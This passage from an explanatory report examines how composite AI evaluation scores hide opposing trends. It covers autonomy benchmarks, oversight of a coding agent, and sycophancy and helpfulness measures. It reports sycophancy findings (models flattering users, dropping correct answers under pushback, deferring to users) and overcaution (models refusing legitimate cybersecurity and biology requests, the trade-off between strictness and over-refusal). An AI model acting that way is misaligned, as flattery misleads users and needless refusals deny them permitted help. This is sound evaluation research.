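The two models with the highest overall scores show how much opposing differences can cancel out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) averages 54.6 and Claude 4.1 Opus, from August 2025, averages 53.4, a gap small enough to be chance. The later model is 28.7 points better at correcting misinformation, 20.4 better at avoiding value manipulation and 13.7 better at encouraging learning, but 65.3 points worse at maintaining social boundaries. The other two behaviours differ by less than five points each. Somebody who was getting emotionally attached to the assistant would have noticed the weaker boundaries, but could not have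 predicted them from the overall score.

The fall in social boundaries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, the first section's example of dilution, also involved some cancellation. Improvements in other scores offset part of the loss, so the average fell by 8.7 points instead of almost 13.

### What the average of six can mean

The six scores have an alpha of 0.39 across the 25 models, which is too low to treat their average as a measure of one underlying disposition to support users. The average could still be a legitimate formative index, but then the choice of scores must be justified.

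Sturgeon and colleagues chose behaviours that covered a range of theories of agency, resembled real use and were practical to mark automatically. They dropped two candidates. One was following tedious but harmless instructions, which they considered a form of support for autonomy but found hard to test realistically. The choice matters a good deal, as removing a behaviour shows. Without social boundaries, xAI would lead with 43.3 and Anthropic would have 39.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would drop from first place to sixth. (The developer averages aren't quite like for like in any case. Anthropic's eight models go back to February 2024, and both of xAI's are from 2025.)

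The trade-off between keeping boundaries and leaving users' eccentric values alone seems to be more a feature of Anthropic's models than a general law. The two scores correlate at −0.65 across all 25 models, but at only −0.17 among the 17 from other developers. This weakens the case for explaining Anthropic's profile by a single trait, a readiness to resist what users want, which should raise the first score and lower the second. A low score on value manipulation may not be entirely bad, because the tests deliberately use values that most people would consider unwise, and some users would want a friend to tell them so.

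The marking is reliable enough for differences of this size. Four AI judges marked 20 of the models, and their rankings of those models on each behaviour correlated with o3's at 0.91 or more. Agreement between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on individual replies was weaker for encouraging learning (0.63) than for deferring decisions (0.93). The average therefore combines a behaviour that judges mark consistently with one on which they often disagree.

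Sturgeon and colleagues have since tested nine models from 2026, with 100 tests per behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 72.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 71.3, while the other seven models scored between 30.9 and 44.2. These are overall averages, so they don't show whether Anthropic's models still rank last on value manipulation.

The newer results show how each behaviour responds to a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The models received one prompt with instructions to support the user's autonomy and another with instructions to follow requests directly and efficiently. Sonnet 4.6's average score was 6.5 points higher with the autonomy prompt. It gained 27.1 points on value manipulation and 10.6 on clarifying questions, lost 7.9 on social boundaries, and changed less on the other three behaviours. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 51.4 points on deferring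 decisions and lost 8.3 on value manipulation. With so few tests, the losses of about eight points could be noise, but the gains of 27.1 and 51.4 points are too large to be explained that way. The autonomy prompt also names three of the tested behaviours, so some of the gain comes from the models simply following instructions.

A later benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), tests many criteria in the same kinds of conversation but reports the definition and results of each one separately.

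*HAS-Bench* (2026) varies how much control a person has when working with AI agents. More control led to better average outcomes in both coding and research, with scores of 70.0 and 82.7 at the highest level of control, but interaction quality followed different trends in the two fields. A score that combined outcomes with interaction quality would therefore hide what extra control did in at least one field.

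### Oversight of a coding agent

How independently an agent works also depends on how closely people supervise it. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it is working.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. So experienced users check fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often once work has started.

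Suppose a company wants one oversight score, so it averages the share of sessions without full automatic approval and the share of turns that users interrupt. Between new and experienced users, the first figure falls from about 80% to 60% and the second rises from 5% to 9%. The score drops from 42.5 to 34.5, and a manager concludes that experienced users have become careless. Another analyst first divides each figure by its value for new users. For experienced users, the figures are then 0.75 and 1.8, which average about 1.28, so oversight seems to have risen by more than a quarter. If a third analyst weights the original percentages so that the second counts five times as much as the first, the score doesn't change. All three scores use the same data, and none of them shows that users have switched from one way of supervising to another.

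Anthropic explains the figures as a switch in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a single decision produces both of the opposite changes in the figures.

Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. New users start with approval switched on, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they never liked. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten, and may have worked this way from early on.

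The interruption rate also combines different reasons for interrupting. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which is oversight in the ordinary sense. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A rise from 5% to 9% could come from better supervision, more impatience or both, and Anthropic does not break the reasons down by users' level of experience.

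The two figures also don't show whether users catch the important mistakes. This matters because Anthropic uses the results to argue against rules that would make people approve every action, and such rules would slow down a product it sells. The figures undermine the idea that automatic approval means nobody is watching, but they don't show that watching works as well as approving each action.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency too. An "autonomy" score that deducted points for questions would be lower on the tasks where Claude has the most decisions to make.

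Anthropic also uses the length of a turn as a rough measure of autonomy, but notes that faster models and parallel sub-agents shorten turns while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic attributes the steady median to an influx of new users, who give the agent less freedom. If that is right, experienced users could have been giving it much more freedom without changing the median.

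## Scores for sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have used the word for abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, echoing a user's political opinions, praising mediocre work and comforting someone who has behaved badly. They largely agree that sycophancy is a problem, but agree much less on what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a survey by Ye and colleagues in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem. When the same experts rated individual cases, their agreement was only 0.184 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

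The behaviours can also change separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise lie along different directions in a model's activations, and that each can be increased or reduced without affecting the others. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a language model rated 175 responses spanning seven levels of sycophancy. Flattery, over-eagerness and positive tone rose steeply with the level. Conformity to the user's beliefs peaked at 1.68 out of 4 at one level above neutral, and fell to 0.96 at the two highest levels. There were only 25 responses per level, but a total of these ratings would clearly reflect flattery more than agreement.

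### Eight items and three facets

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire for conversations that have no right answer, such as those about relationships or moral dilemmas. They started with 30 items and kept eight, which fall into three facets:

- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points (reversed) and questioned the user's assumptions (reversed).
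- Obsequiousness: it flattered the user excessively, seemed eager to please and put getting into the user's good graces first.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

Study 2 had 291 participants, who each read one of sixteen conversations between a user and a chatbot. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each of the eight items, and the total score is the average of those ratings. They also rated how much they trusted the chatbot, whether they would use it and how good its information was. Study 3 repeated this with 295 new people and different conversations.

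In Study 2, trust correlated at −0.26 with obsequiousness and +0.24 with excitement, but only −0.08 with the total score. Rehani and colleagues report the correlations in the table's first three columns. The last two columns are this report's calculations from those correlations, using the suppression formula from the section on arithmetic and the correlation of 0.32 between obsequiousness and excitement in both studies.

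| Rating of the chatbot | Total | Obsequiousness | Excitement | Variance explained by total | Variance explained by the two facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Study 2 | −0.08 | −0.26 | +0.24 | 0.6% | 18% |
| Trust, Study 3 | −0.11 | −0.34 | +0.25 | 1.2% | 26% |
| Intention to use, Study 2 | −0.01 | −0.18 | +0.29 | under 0.1% | 17% |
| Intention to use, Study 3 | −0.01 | −0.23 | +0.32 | under 0.1% | 23% |
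| Information quality, Study 2 | −0.11 | −0.27 | +0.26 | 1.2% | 21% |
| Information quality, Study 3 | −0.11 | −0.33 | +0.26 | 1.2% | 26% |

The facet scores suggest that people care quite a lot about sycophancy when they decide whether to use a chatbot, and that they like one part of what the scale measures and dislike another. Someone who had only the total score would conclude that they don't care. The opposite signs appear in the raw correlations and again in the second sample, so this is a firmer case of cancellation than most of the psychopathy results.

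The total is only weakly correlated with trust partly because three of its eight items measure uncritical agreement, which is almost unrelated to trust (−0.01 and +0.02). Excitement also counts for less in the total than the other facets because it has only two items and its scores vary less. If the three facets were standardised and weighted equally, the total's correlation with trust would be about −0.01 in Study 2 and −0.03 in Study 3. The correlation of −0.11 in Study 3, which only just reached significance (p = 0.0498), is therefore due more to the number of items per facet than to sycophancy as a whole.

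Alpha was 0.86 in Study 2 and 0.83 in Study 3, and hierarchical omega was 0.70 and 0.61, so most of the variance in the total score comes from something all eight items share. A one-factor model still fitted significantly worse than a three-factor model, but a researcher who checked only alpha would not have known this.

### A contrast that the total handles well

The chatbots in these conversations had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. In Study 2 the flattering chatbots scored higher on all three facets, with standardised effects of 2.17 for uncritical agreement, 1.85 for obsequiousness and 0.46 for excitement. The effect on the total score was 2.32, larger than on any single facet. In Study 3 the effects ranged from 0.5 to 1.57, again all in the same direction.

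The total score is a good way, and probably the best available, to tell whether a system prompt has made an assistant sycophantic. But the same items with the same weights are almost no use for predicting whether people will trust the assistant.

The difference matters when a team tries to lower the score. To cut the total by a quarter of a point, the team can reduce obsequiousness by two thirds of a point or excitement by a whole point. If the correlations reflect causes, the first change would make people trust the assistant more and the second would make them trust it less, even though both improve the total by the same amount.

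### How far to trust the opposing signs

It is doubtful whether the correlations reflect causes, though, because the same people rated both the facets and trust. A rater who disliked a chatbot for some other reason might give it lower scores for trust and enthusiasm and a higher score for flattery. The wording makes this easier. Raters were asked whether the flattery was *excessive*, which is already a complaint, whereas calling a chatbot enthusiastic is not obviously one. Part of the gap between −0.26 and +0.24 could therefore come from the use of disapproving words for one facet and approving words for the other. Having separate groups rate the facets and trust would settle much of this.

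The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else. Rehani and colleagues point out that people who are being flattered may think the chatbot is right. The negative link with obsequiousness might therefore be weaker, or reversed, among actual users.

A more basic objection is that excitement may not belong in a sycophancy score. The researchers started from dictionary definitions that mention servility, insincerity and personal gain but not enthusiasm, and they suggest that excitement is the facet sycophancy could most easily do without. They also wrote items about sincerity, but dropped them because they gave inconsistent results in the analysis. Without excitement, an equally weighted sum of the other two facets would correlate with trust at about −0.15 in Study 2 and −0.19 in Study 3. These figures are less misleading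 than −0.08, but still much weaker than the correlation for obsequiousness alone, because uncritical agreement still dilutes them.

Automated ratings may hide differences between the facets of sycophancy. In Study 4, three language models rated all 838 conversations in the pool. People's ratings of excitement had differed by about 0.4 points between the two versions of the chatbot. The language models' ratings differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points, nearly as much as their ratings of the other facets. The models may have detected enthusiasm that people missed, or they may have classed a chatbot as sycophantic and scored it higher on every facet as a result. In the second case, a team using automated raters could find that the three facets always rise and fall together, when human raters would have distinguished them.

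### When the score rises and the judgement stays put

A composite score can also change when the behaviour people worry about has not. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) show this in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used posts whose top-ranked comment said yes.

The total score adds four yes-or-no indicators. Validation (comforting the user), indirectness (offering suggestions instead of clear guidance) and framing (accepting the user's account of the problem) come from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark that defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", or self-image. A judge decides the fourth, positivity, by comparing two responses.

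Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite each human comment to be more *receptive*, meaning it acknowledged the other person's view, hedged its claims and stressed common ground, without changing the verdict. The rewrites were 1.50 standard deviations more receptive than the originals, and 97.9% kept the verdict. The sycophancy total still rose sharply. Most of the rise came from validation and positivity, and the judge found both in almost every rewrite. Indirectness and framing rose less. The framing result is the least reliable, because the judge's prompt for it accidentally included some instructions about validation.

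A comment that tells someone they behaved badly scores as more sycophantic if it says so kindly. The total score reflects a real change in the manner of the comments, but readers are wrong to take it as a measure of whether the adviser gives in.

In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original responses with kinder, more receptive rewrites that reached the same verdict. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the rewrites (1.00 on a scale from −2 to +2), and they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote the rewrites (0.99). Participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong favoured the rewrites slightly more, by 1.66 points, so sympathy with that person doesn't explain the preference.

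Quality rose by only 0.13 points for responses originally written by a language model. These were already much more receptive than the human comments, which came from a forum where insults are common. The experiment therefore provides limited evidence about making today's assistants even gentler. Using people's preferences to show that something isn't flattery is also questionable, since people like flattery. Holding the verdict fixed removes the crudest version of this problem, but the experiment measured only stated preferences, not whether anyone behaved better afterwards.

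Isley and colleagues also measured deference directly. They gave a model the same story twice, once in the user's own words and once about a "Person A". A pair scores 1 if the model blames the user less in the first telling, 0 if it blames the user more, and one half if its judgement is the same. The deference score is the average across pairs. Telling the models to be more receptive raised deference from 0.47 to 0.56 in Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 in Gemini 3.7 Flash. When each model instead wrote its answer first and then rewrote it receptively, deference hardly changed (0.48 and 0.50), although receptiveness rose by 1.4 and 2.1 standard deviations. A total made of validation, positivity, indirectness and framing would probably rise under both methods, even though only the first made the models noticeably more deferential.

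The deference score can also hide opposing effects. A model that goes easier on the user in a fifth of cases and harder in another fifth scores 0.50, which Isley and colleagues read as indifference to who is telling the story. Yet the model's judgment depends on who is telling the story in two fifths of cases. Reporting the shares of easier, harder and unchanged judgments separately would distinguish this model from an indifferent one.

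### Three measures across training

If sycophancy is several behaviours, a single training stage may well raise some and lower others. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. A *base* model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example answers, and *preference training* teaches it to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning, while the final SmolLM3 is a blend of two earlier versions.

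They ran three benchmarks at every stage. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion. *ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with a plain average of the three added.

| Step | Model | Drops correct answers | Sides with opinions | Social sycophancy | Average |
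|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to fine-tuned | SmolLM3 3B | −12.5 | +20.4 | +35.4 | +14.4 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | −17.9 | +8.0 | +31.0 | +7.0 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | −8.1 | +12.7 | +27.0 | +10.5 |
| Fine-tuned to preference-trained | SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 | +3.2 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Preference-trained to final | SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
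| | OLMo 3 7B | +4.1 | +11.7 | −1.1 | +4.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

In all three families, one measure falls and the other two rise between the base and fine-tuned models. This is suggestive, but base models are hard to test because many of their answers are incoherent. Only 15% to 48% of their *ELEPHANT* responses remained after filtering. The table omits an intermediate stage of SmolLM3, when its rate of dropping correct answers was 24.5%. Fine-tuning itself then more than doubled that rate, to 53.4%.

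Tülu's preference training is a cleaner example, since the model answers coherently both before and after it. After the training, the model was 5.8 points less likely to drop a correct answer and 7.2 points more likely to side with the user's opinions, but the average of the three measures moved by only 0.2. A developer who tracked only that average would have concluded that preference training had not changed sycophancy.

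### Opposing changes inside a benchmark

Each benchmark is also a composite. SycEval, for example, combines mathematical and medical questions. Between the base and fine-tuned versions of Tülu, the rate of dropping correct answers fell from 54.6% to 27.6% in mathematics but rose from 61.2% to 79.6% in medicine. SmolLM3's rate fell by 28.6 points in mathematics and rose by 19.9 points in medicine. OLMo's rate fell by 29.9 points in mathematics and barely changed in medicine.

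Even the direction of Tülu's overall change depends on the mix of questions. A model can drop a correct answer only if it gave one, so the overall rate gives more weight to subjects the model answers well. The published rates imply that mathematics made up about a third of the base model's cases and more than half of the fine-tuned model's. If the mix had not changed, the overall rate would have risen from 59% to about 62% instead of falling to 51%.

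The most striking case is *ELEPHANT*, which Yang and colleagues scored on three kinds of text, for a total of seven measures. During OLMo's preference training, on posts where the user was in the wrong, validation rose by 13.6 points and indirectness by 18.1, while acceptance of the user's framing fell by 17.2. The seven measures changed by an average of 9.4 points, ignoring direction, but their mean rose by only 1.2. The headline *ELEPHANT* score rose by 4.0 because it averages four of the seven measures and leaves out the two that changed most.

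After preference training, OLMo comforted users more and questioned their story more often in open conversation. These changes alone would bring it close to the kind of adviser that Isley and colleagues recommend, but it also became more willing to clear everybody when pressed for a verdict. When it had to give a one-word verdict on two tellings of the same dispute, one from each side, it cleared both parties in 87.6% of cases, up from 81.1% before the training.

 

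### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the fine-tuned models are already about as sycophantic as the final ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis to argue that preference training amplifies any sycophancy in the preferences. In Tülu, whether preference training appears to increase sycophancy depends on the measure.

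The argument that preference training contributes little to sycophancy also rests partly on an average. Across the nine pairs of model and benchmark, the score after fine-tuning is on average 100.2% of the final score, but the individual figures range from 85.1% to 125.4%, so later training changed some of these behaviours considerably, in both directions. The results still support the narrower claim that most of the scores were already high before preference training began. However, they come from three small models, whose fine-tuning data includes text written by larger models that had already been through preference training.

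Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured preferences directly by calculating how often people chose the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. In a dataset called Community Alignment, the overall gap was only +1.5 points. Annotators favoured the more agreeable response when users made valid factual claims (+4.1), but the less agreeable one when users made unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7). Cancellation between these opposing preferences explains only part of the small overall gap, since the two responses were equally agreeable in 69.8% of comparisons. The pattern also does not hold in every dataset. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, the gap for invalid moral and interpersonal claims was +23.4.

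Counting how often a model agrees with users is a poor way to measure sycophancy unless you also check whether the users are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do better by counting only inappropriate agreement. But their measure doesn't penalise a model for contradicting a user who is right, so a model that disagreed with every user would get a perfect score.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models made to keep their answers could still revise them for good reasons. A refinement designed to separate the two behaviours raised the number of settings that worked selectively from 5 to 10 out of 36.

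A model can improve both at keeping correct answers under pressure and at correcting wrong ones. During Tülu's preference training, the share of correct answers it dropped under pressure fell from 50.9% to 45.1%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected after an objection rose from 70.0% to 78.5%. In a count of all changed answers, these improvements would have offset each other.

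## Scores for helpfulness

A helpfulness score usually combines even more behaviours than a sycophancy score. It commonly merges at least six things:

- correctness: whether the answer is true
- completeness: whether it covers everything the user needs
- following instructions: whether it keeps to the format, language and limits the user set
- tone: whether it is friendly, blunt or preachy
- length
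- answering at all, rather than refusing

The qualities combined in a helpfulness score often conflict. A longer answer can cover more but has more room for mistakes, and an assistant that refuses nothing will sometimes help with something harmful.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

An average of benchmark scores at least has weights that a reader can look up, but a preference vote doesn't. Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back and compares two answers. One covers every step but gets a deadline wrong, and the other is short and correct. The tenant's choice depends on how much completeness and correctness matter to them, and on whether they notice the mistake, but the vote records only which answer won. A simple model of many such votes is

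log-odds of choosing A over B = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

where each Δ is how much better A is on one part, and each w is how much that part sways the voters. If an update makes answers more complete but less correct, and the two terms are equal and opposite, the new version wins half the votes against the old one. To estimate the weights, a researcher has to score each part separately as well.

A judge model (a language model that grades answers) also has to weigh the parts of helpfulness when it rates an answer from 1 to 5, and different judges may weigh them differently. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 12 judge models and found that replacing ratings with lists of yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45. They attribute the lower agreement with ratings to both vague criteria and the rating scale, so different weights are at most part of the explanation.

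### Refusing more of everything

Suppose an update makes an assistant refuse 95% of harmful requests, up from 80%, but answer only 80% of harmless ones, down from 95%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 87.5% before and after the update, even though the assistant now helps with a quarter as many harmful requests and refuses four times as many harmless ones.

The unchanged score correctly reflects that the assistant is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it has become stricter. Whether the added strictness is an improvement depends on how many requests are harmful and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, the update prevents 1.5 harmful answers and adds about 149 refusals of harmless requests, or 99 for each harmful answer it prevents. In balanced accuracy, these changes cancel out. The extra refusals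 could be justified if the harmful requests are for nerve agent recipes, but not if they are for rude limericks.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 21 open-weight models, many of them a few years old. The table shows its results for five models on OR-Bench, a test of requests that look risky. The last column is 100 minus the average of the two error rates.

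| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Gives unsafe answers to toxic requests | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 99.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 95.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 85.0 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 73.8 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refuses harmless requests but gives unsafe answers to nearly a third of toxic ones. A model that made each mistake 15% of the time would have the same balanced score. Qwen-2.5-7B handles both kinds of request well, so avoiding one mistake doesn't require making more of the other, at least on this test.

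Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), whereas on the benchmarks in the first section, models that refused more harmful requests clearly answered fewer harmless ones. The difference may come partly from weak models such as Airavata-7B, which often make both mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting its vulnerability to harmful requests, but with 21 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41. Their two judge models agreed well on refusals but disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe.

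Newer models also improve on some behaviours while getting worse on related ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refuses more legitimate ones. It is markedly less sycophantic, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Refusals can affect capability scores too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how testers handled Claude Fable 5, which refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Customers who get the substitute answers need the first set, while anyone who wants to know what Fable 5 itself will do needs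 the second. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, published only scores that combined the two models' answers.

### Correct answers in the wrong language

A model can also improve on a scored behaviour by getting worse at an unscored one. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) studied a technique for improving mathematical reasoning in many languages. It finds the directions in a model's internal activations that vary with language, called a language subspace, and suppresses them in the middle layers, on the theory that they interfere with reasoning. The researchers tested 37 versions of the technique on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in each of eleven languages.

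Most of the gains in accuracy came from versions that often made the model answer in a different language from the question. Punglia and colleagues therefore measured *joint accuracy*, which counts a response only if the answer is correct and the response is in the language of the question.

| Version | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
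| Highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Highest joint accuracy | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The version with the highest accuracy gained three points in accuracy but lost almost nine in joint accuracy. About 18% of its correct answers were in the wrong language. The version with the highest joint accuracy gained 1.6 points, but Punglia and colleagues used the same problems to choose and test it, so the gain may not hold up on new ones.

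An evaluator can't work out joint accuracy from the two separate rates. With 65.75% of responses correct and 80.58% in the right language, anywhere from 46% to 66% could meet both conditions, so the evaluator has to check both on every response.

Joint accuracy counts a response only if it is both correct and in the right language, whereas an average would give partial credit for a correct answer in the wrong language. But opposing changes can still cancel. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75% while the share of responses in the right language fell from 100% to 80%, and correctness was independent of language, joint accuracy would stay at 60%.

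Zhao and colleagues, who developed the technique, reported gains in both accuracy and language. Their released code chooses settings with a composite that adds twice the gain in accuracy to the gain in language fidelity. One more point of accuracy can therefore make up for almost two points of lost fidelity. (Punglia and colleagues note that the code may differ from the version behind the published results.)

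Punglia and colleagues found a similar trade-off by changing only the prompt. When they put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English, another model, GLM-Z1, became 6.5 points more accurate on problems in nine other languages, but its joint accuracy fell by 55.7 points. Explicitly asking for an answer in the user's language reversed most of that drop. Joint accuracy was then 72.5% in one run and 72.0% in another, compared with 70.4% and 73.8% with the original prompts.

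### Precision and recall in legal answers

An answer's scores for correctness and completeness can also differ. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) developed DeCE, which scores the two separately, and tested it on 224 legal questions with reference answers by expert editors. For *precision*, a judge model splits the assistant's answer into claims and finds the share that the reference answer supports. For *recall*, it turns the required parts of the reference answer into a checklist and finds the share that the assistant covered. In their example, the reference supports four of the six claims and the answer meets three of the four requirements, so precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.75.

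Of the five models compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first when the judge gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 4, with full marks on 71.3% of its answers. A Llama model that Yu and colleagues had trained on legal texts got full marks on only 17.0%, the lowest share. Yet this legal model had the highest median precision, at about 0.50 against 0.42 for Gemini, whose median recall was close to 1. Some of that gap in precision may not be real, because the reference answers don't list every valid authority, so a model that cites more valid authorities will more often cite one that isn't listed.

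Yu and colleagues also combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a standard composite that favours recall:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

The example answer scores 0.73. DeCE's composite score correlated at 0.78 with legal experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for the single mark. This comparison may overstate DeCE's advantage, because a wider range of quality tends to raise correlations. The experts judged precision and recall on answers from all five models but gave single marks only to GPT-4o's answers.

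Yu and colleagues weight recall more heavily, partly because their method measures it more accurately. That is a sensible way to get a reliable score, but a lawyer about to file a document in court may care more about whether every citation is right.

### Full marks with something missing

In *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) measured how often a high overall score hides a deficit. Peng wrote 30 detailed requests for travel plans, business analyses and technical documents. Each request covered eight points, such as purpose, audience and method. Models answered each full request and seven shorter versions, each with one point removed. A judge model gave every answer an overall mark from 1 to 5 and a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how well it matched the full request.

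Of 1,440 answers in Chinese, 25.7% got the top overall mark but scored below 0.8 for matching the request. Of 634 answers in English, 58.6% did. One answer got full marks although it left out the intended audience.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Seven of the eight versions left something out, so the model had to guess what the user wanted. The overall marks also hardly varied, since 84.7% of the Chinese answers got a 5. Cancellation can't produce a perfect mark, because no strength can lift an answer above 5 to make up for a fault. More likely, the judge rewarded answers for having all the expected sections, even when their content didn't match the request.

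Two people rated 25 of the answers that had full marks but poor fidelity, and gave them an average of 3.12 out of 5. But they gave an average of only 3.90 to answers with full marks and high fidelity, so poor fidelity accounts for less than half of the gap between 5 and 3.12. The two raters' overall marks agreed no better than chance, though their ratings of fidelity correlated at 0.48.

### Four training methods on five axes

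*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training a model on preferences (PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO). It scored the results on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity (how much repeated answers vary) and proactivity (whether a model that refuses a harmful request also suggests a safe alternative).

No method was best on every measure. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO and KTO held up best on factuality, and PPO and DPO on safety. DPO was also the most proactive but gave long answers, while PPO best balanced proactivity and brevity. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the win rates in earlier studies may reflect style or brevity as well as accuracy.

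Their own averages contain a good example of cancellation. To measure how well each method generalised, they subtracted scores on familiar prompts from scores on a new task, summarising long posts, and averaged the differences. They intended values close to zero to show robustness. The table gives the differences for DPO and plain supervised fine-tuning, where positive numbers mean better scores on the new task.

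| Method | Diversity | Factuality | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.059 | +0.069 | −0.125 | +0.001 |
| DPO | +0.050 | +0.049 | +0.051 | +0.050 |

All three of DPO's scores improved, and each changed less than it did under supervised fine-tuning, which made the model noticeably wordier. But the average makes supervised fine-tuning look almost perfectly robust and DPO less so.

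The conciseness scores are the least reliable, because the judge model agreed with human annotators only 63% of the time on a two-way choice. The change in factuality may also partly reflect a different measuring tool, used only for summaries. All these results come from LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current models.

### Less flattery without more refusal

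If sycophancy is part of why an assistant helps with harmful requests, making it less sycophantic should make it refuse more of them. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained each model on sycophantic answers while adding an internal activation linked to sycophancy. Because the added activation already produced some of the sycophancy, the model learned less of it and was less sycophantic once they removed the activation. Subtracting the activation during training made the model more sycophantic.

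Compared with ordinary training on the same answers, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 53.5 in the largest. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 7.1 points in the smallest model and rose by 1.7 in the largest. When sycophancy rose instead, refusals stayed the same in one model, rose slightly in another and fell modestly in the third. An average of the refusal rate and the share of non-sycophantic answers would have risen by 18 points in the smallest model, even though that model refused fewer harmful requests.

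The results differed when users put pressure on the model, for example by praising it or expressing disappointment. Selected versions with lower sycophancy then refused 14.5 to 26.4 points more often than models with ordinary training. Some of these training recipes were exploratory, so the true benefit may be smaller. Still, the link between sycophancy and refusal seems to depend on how people ask.

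### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

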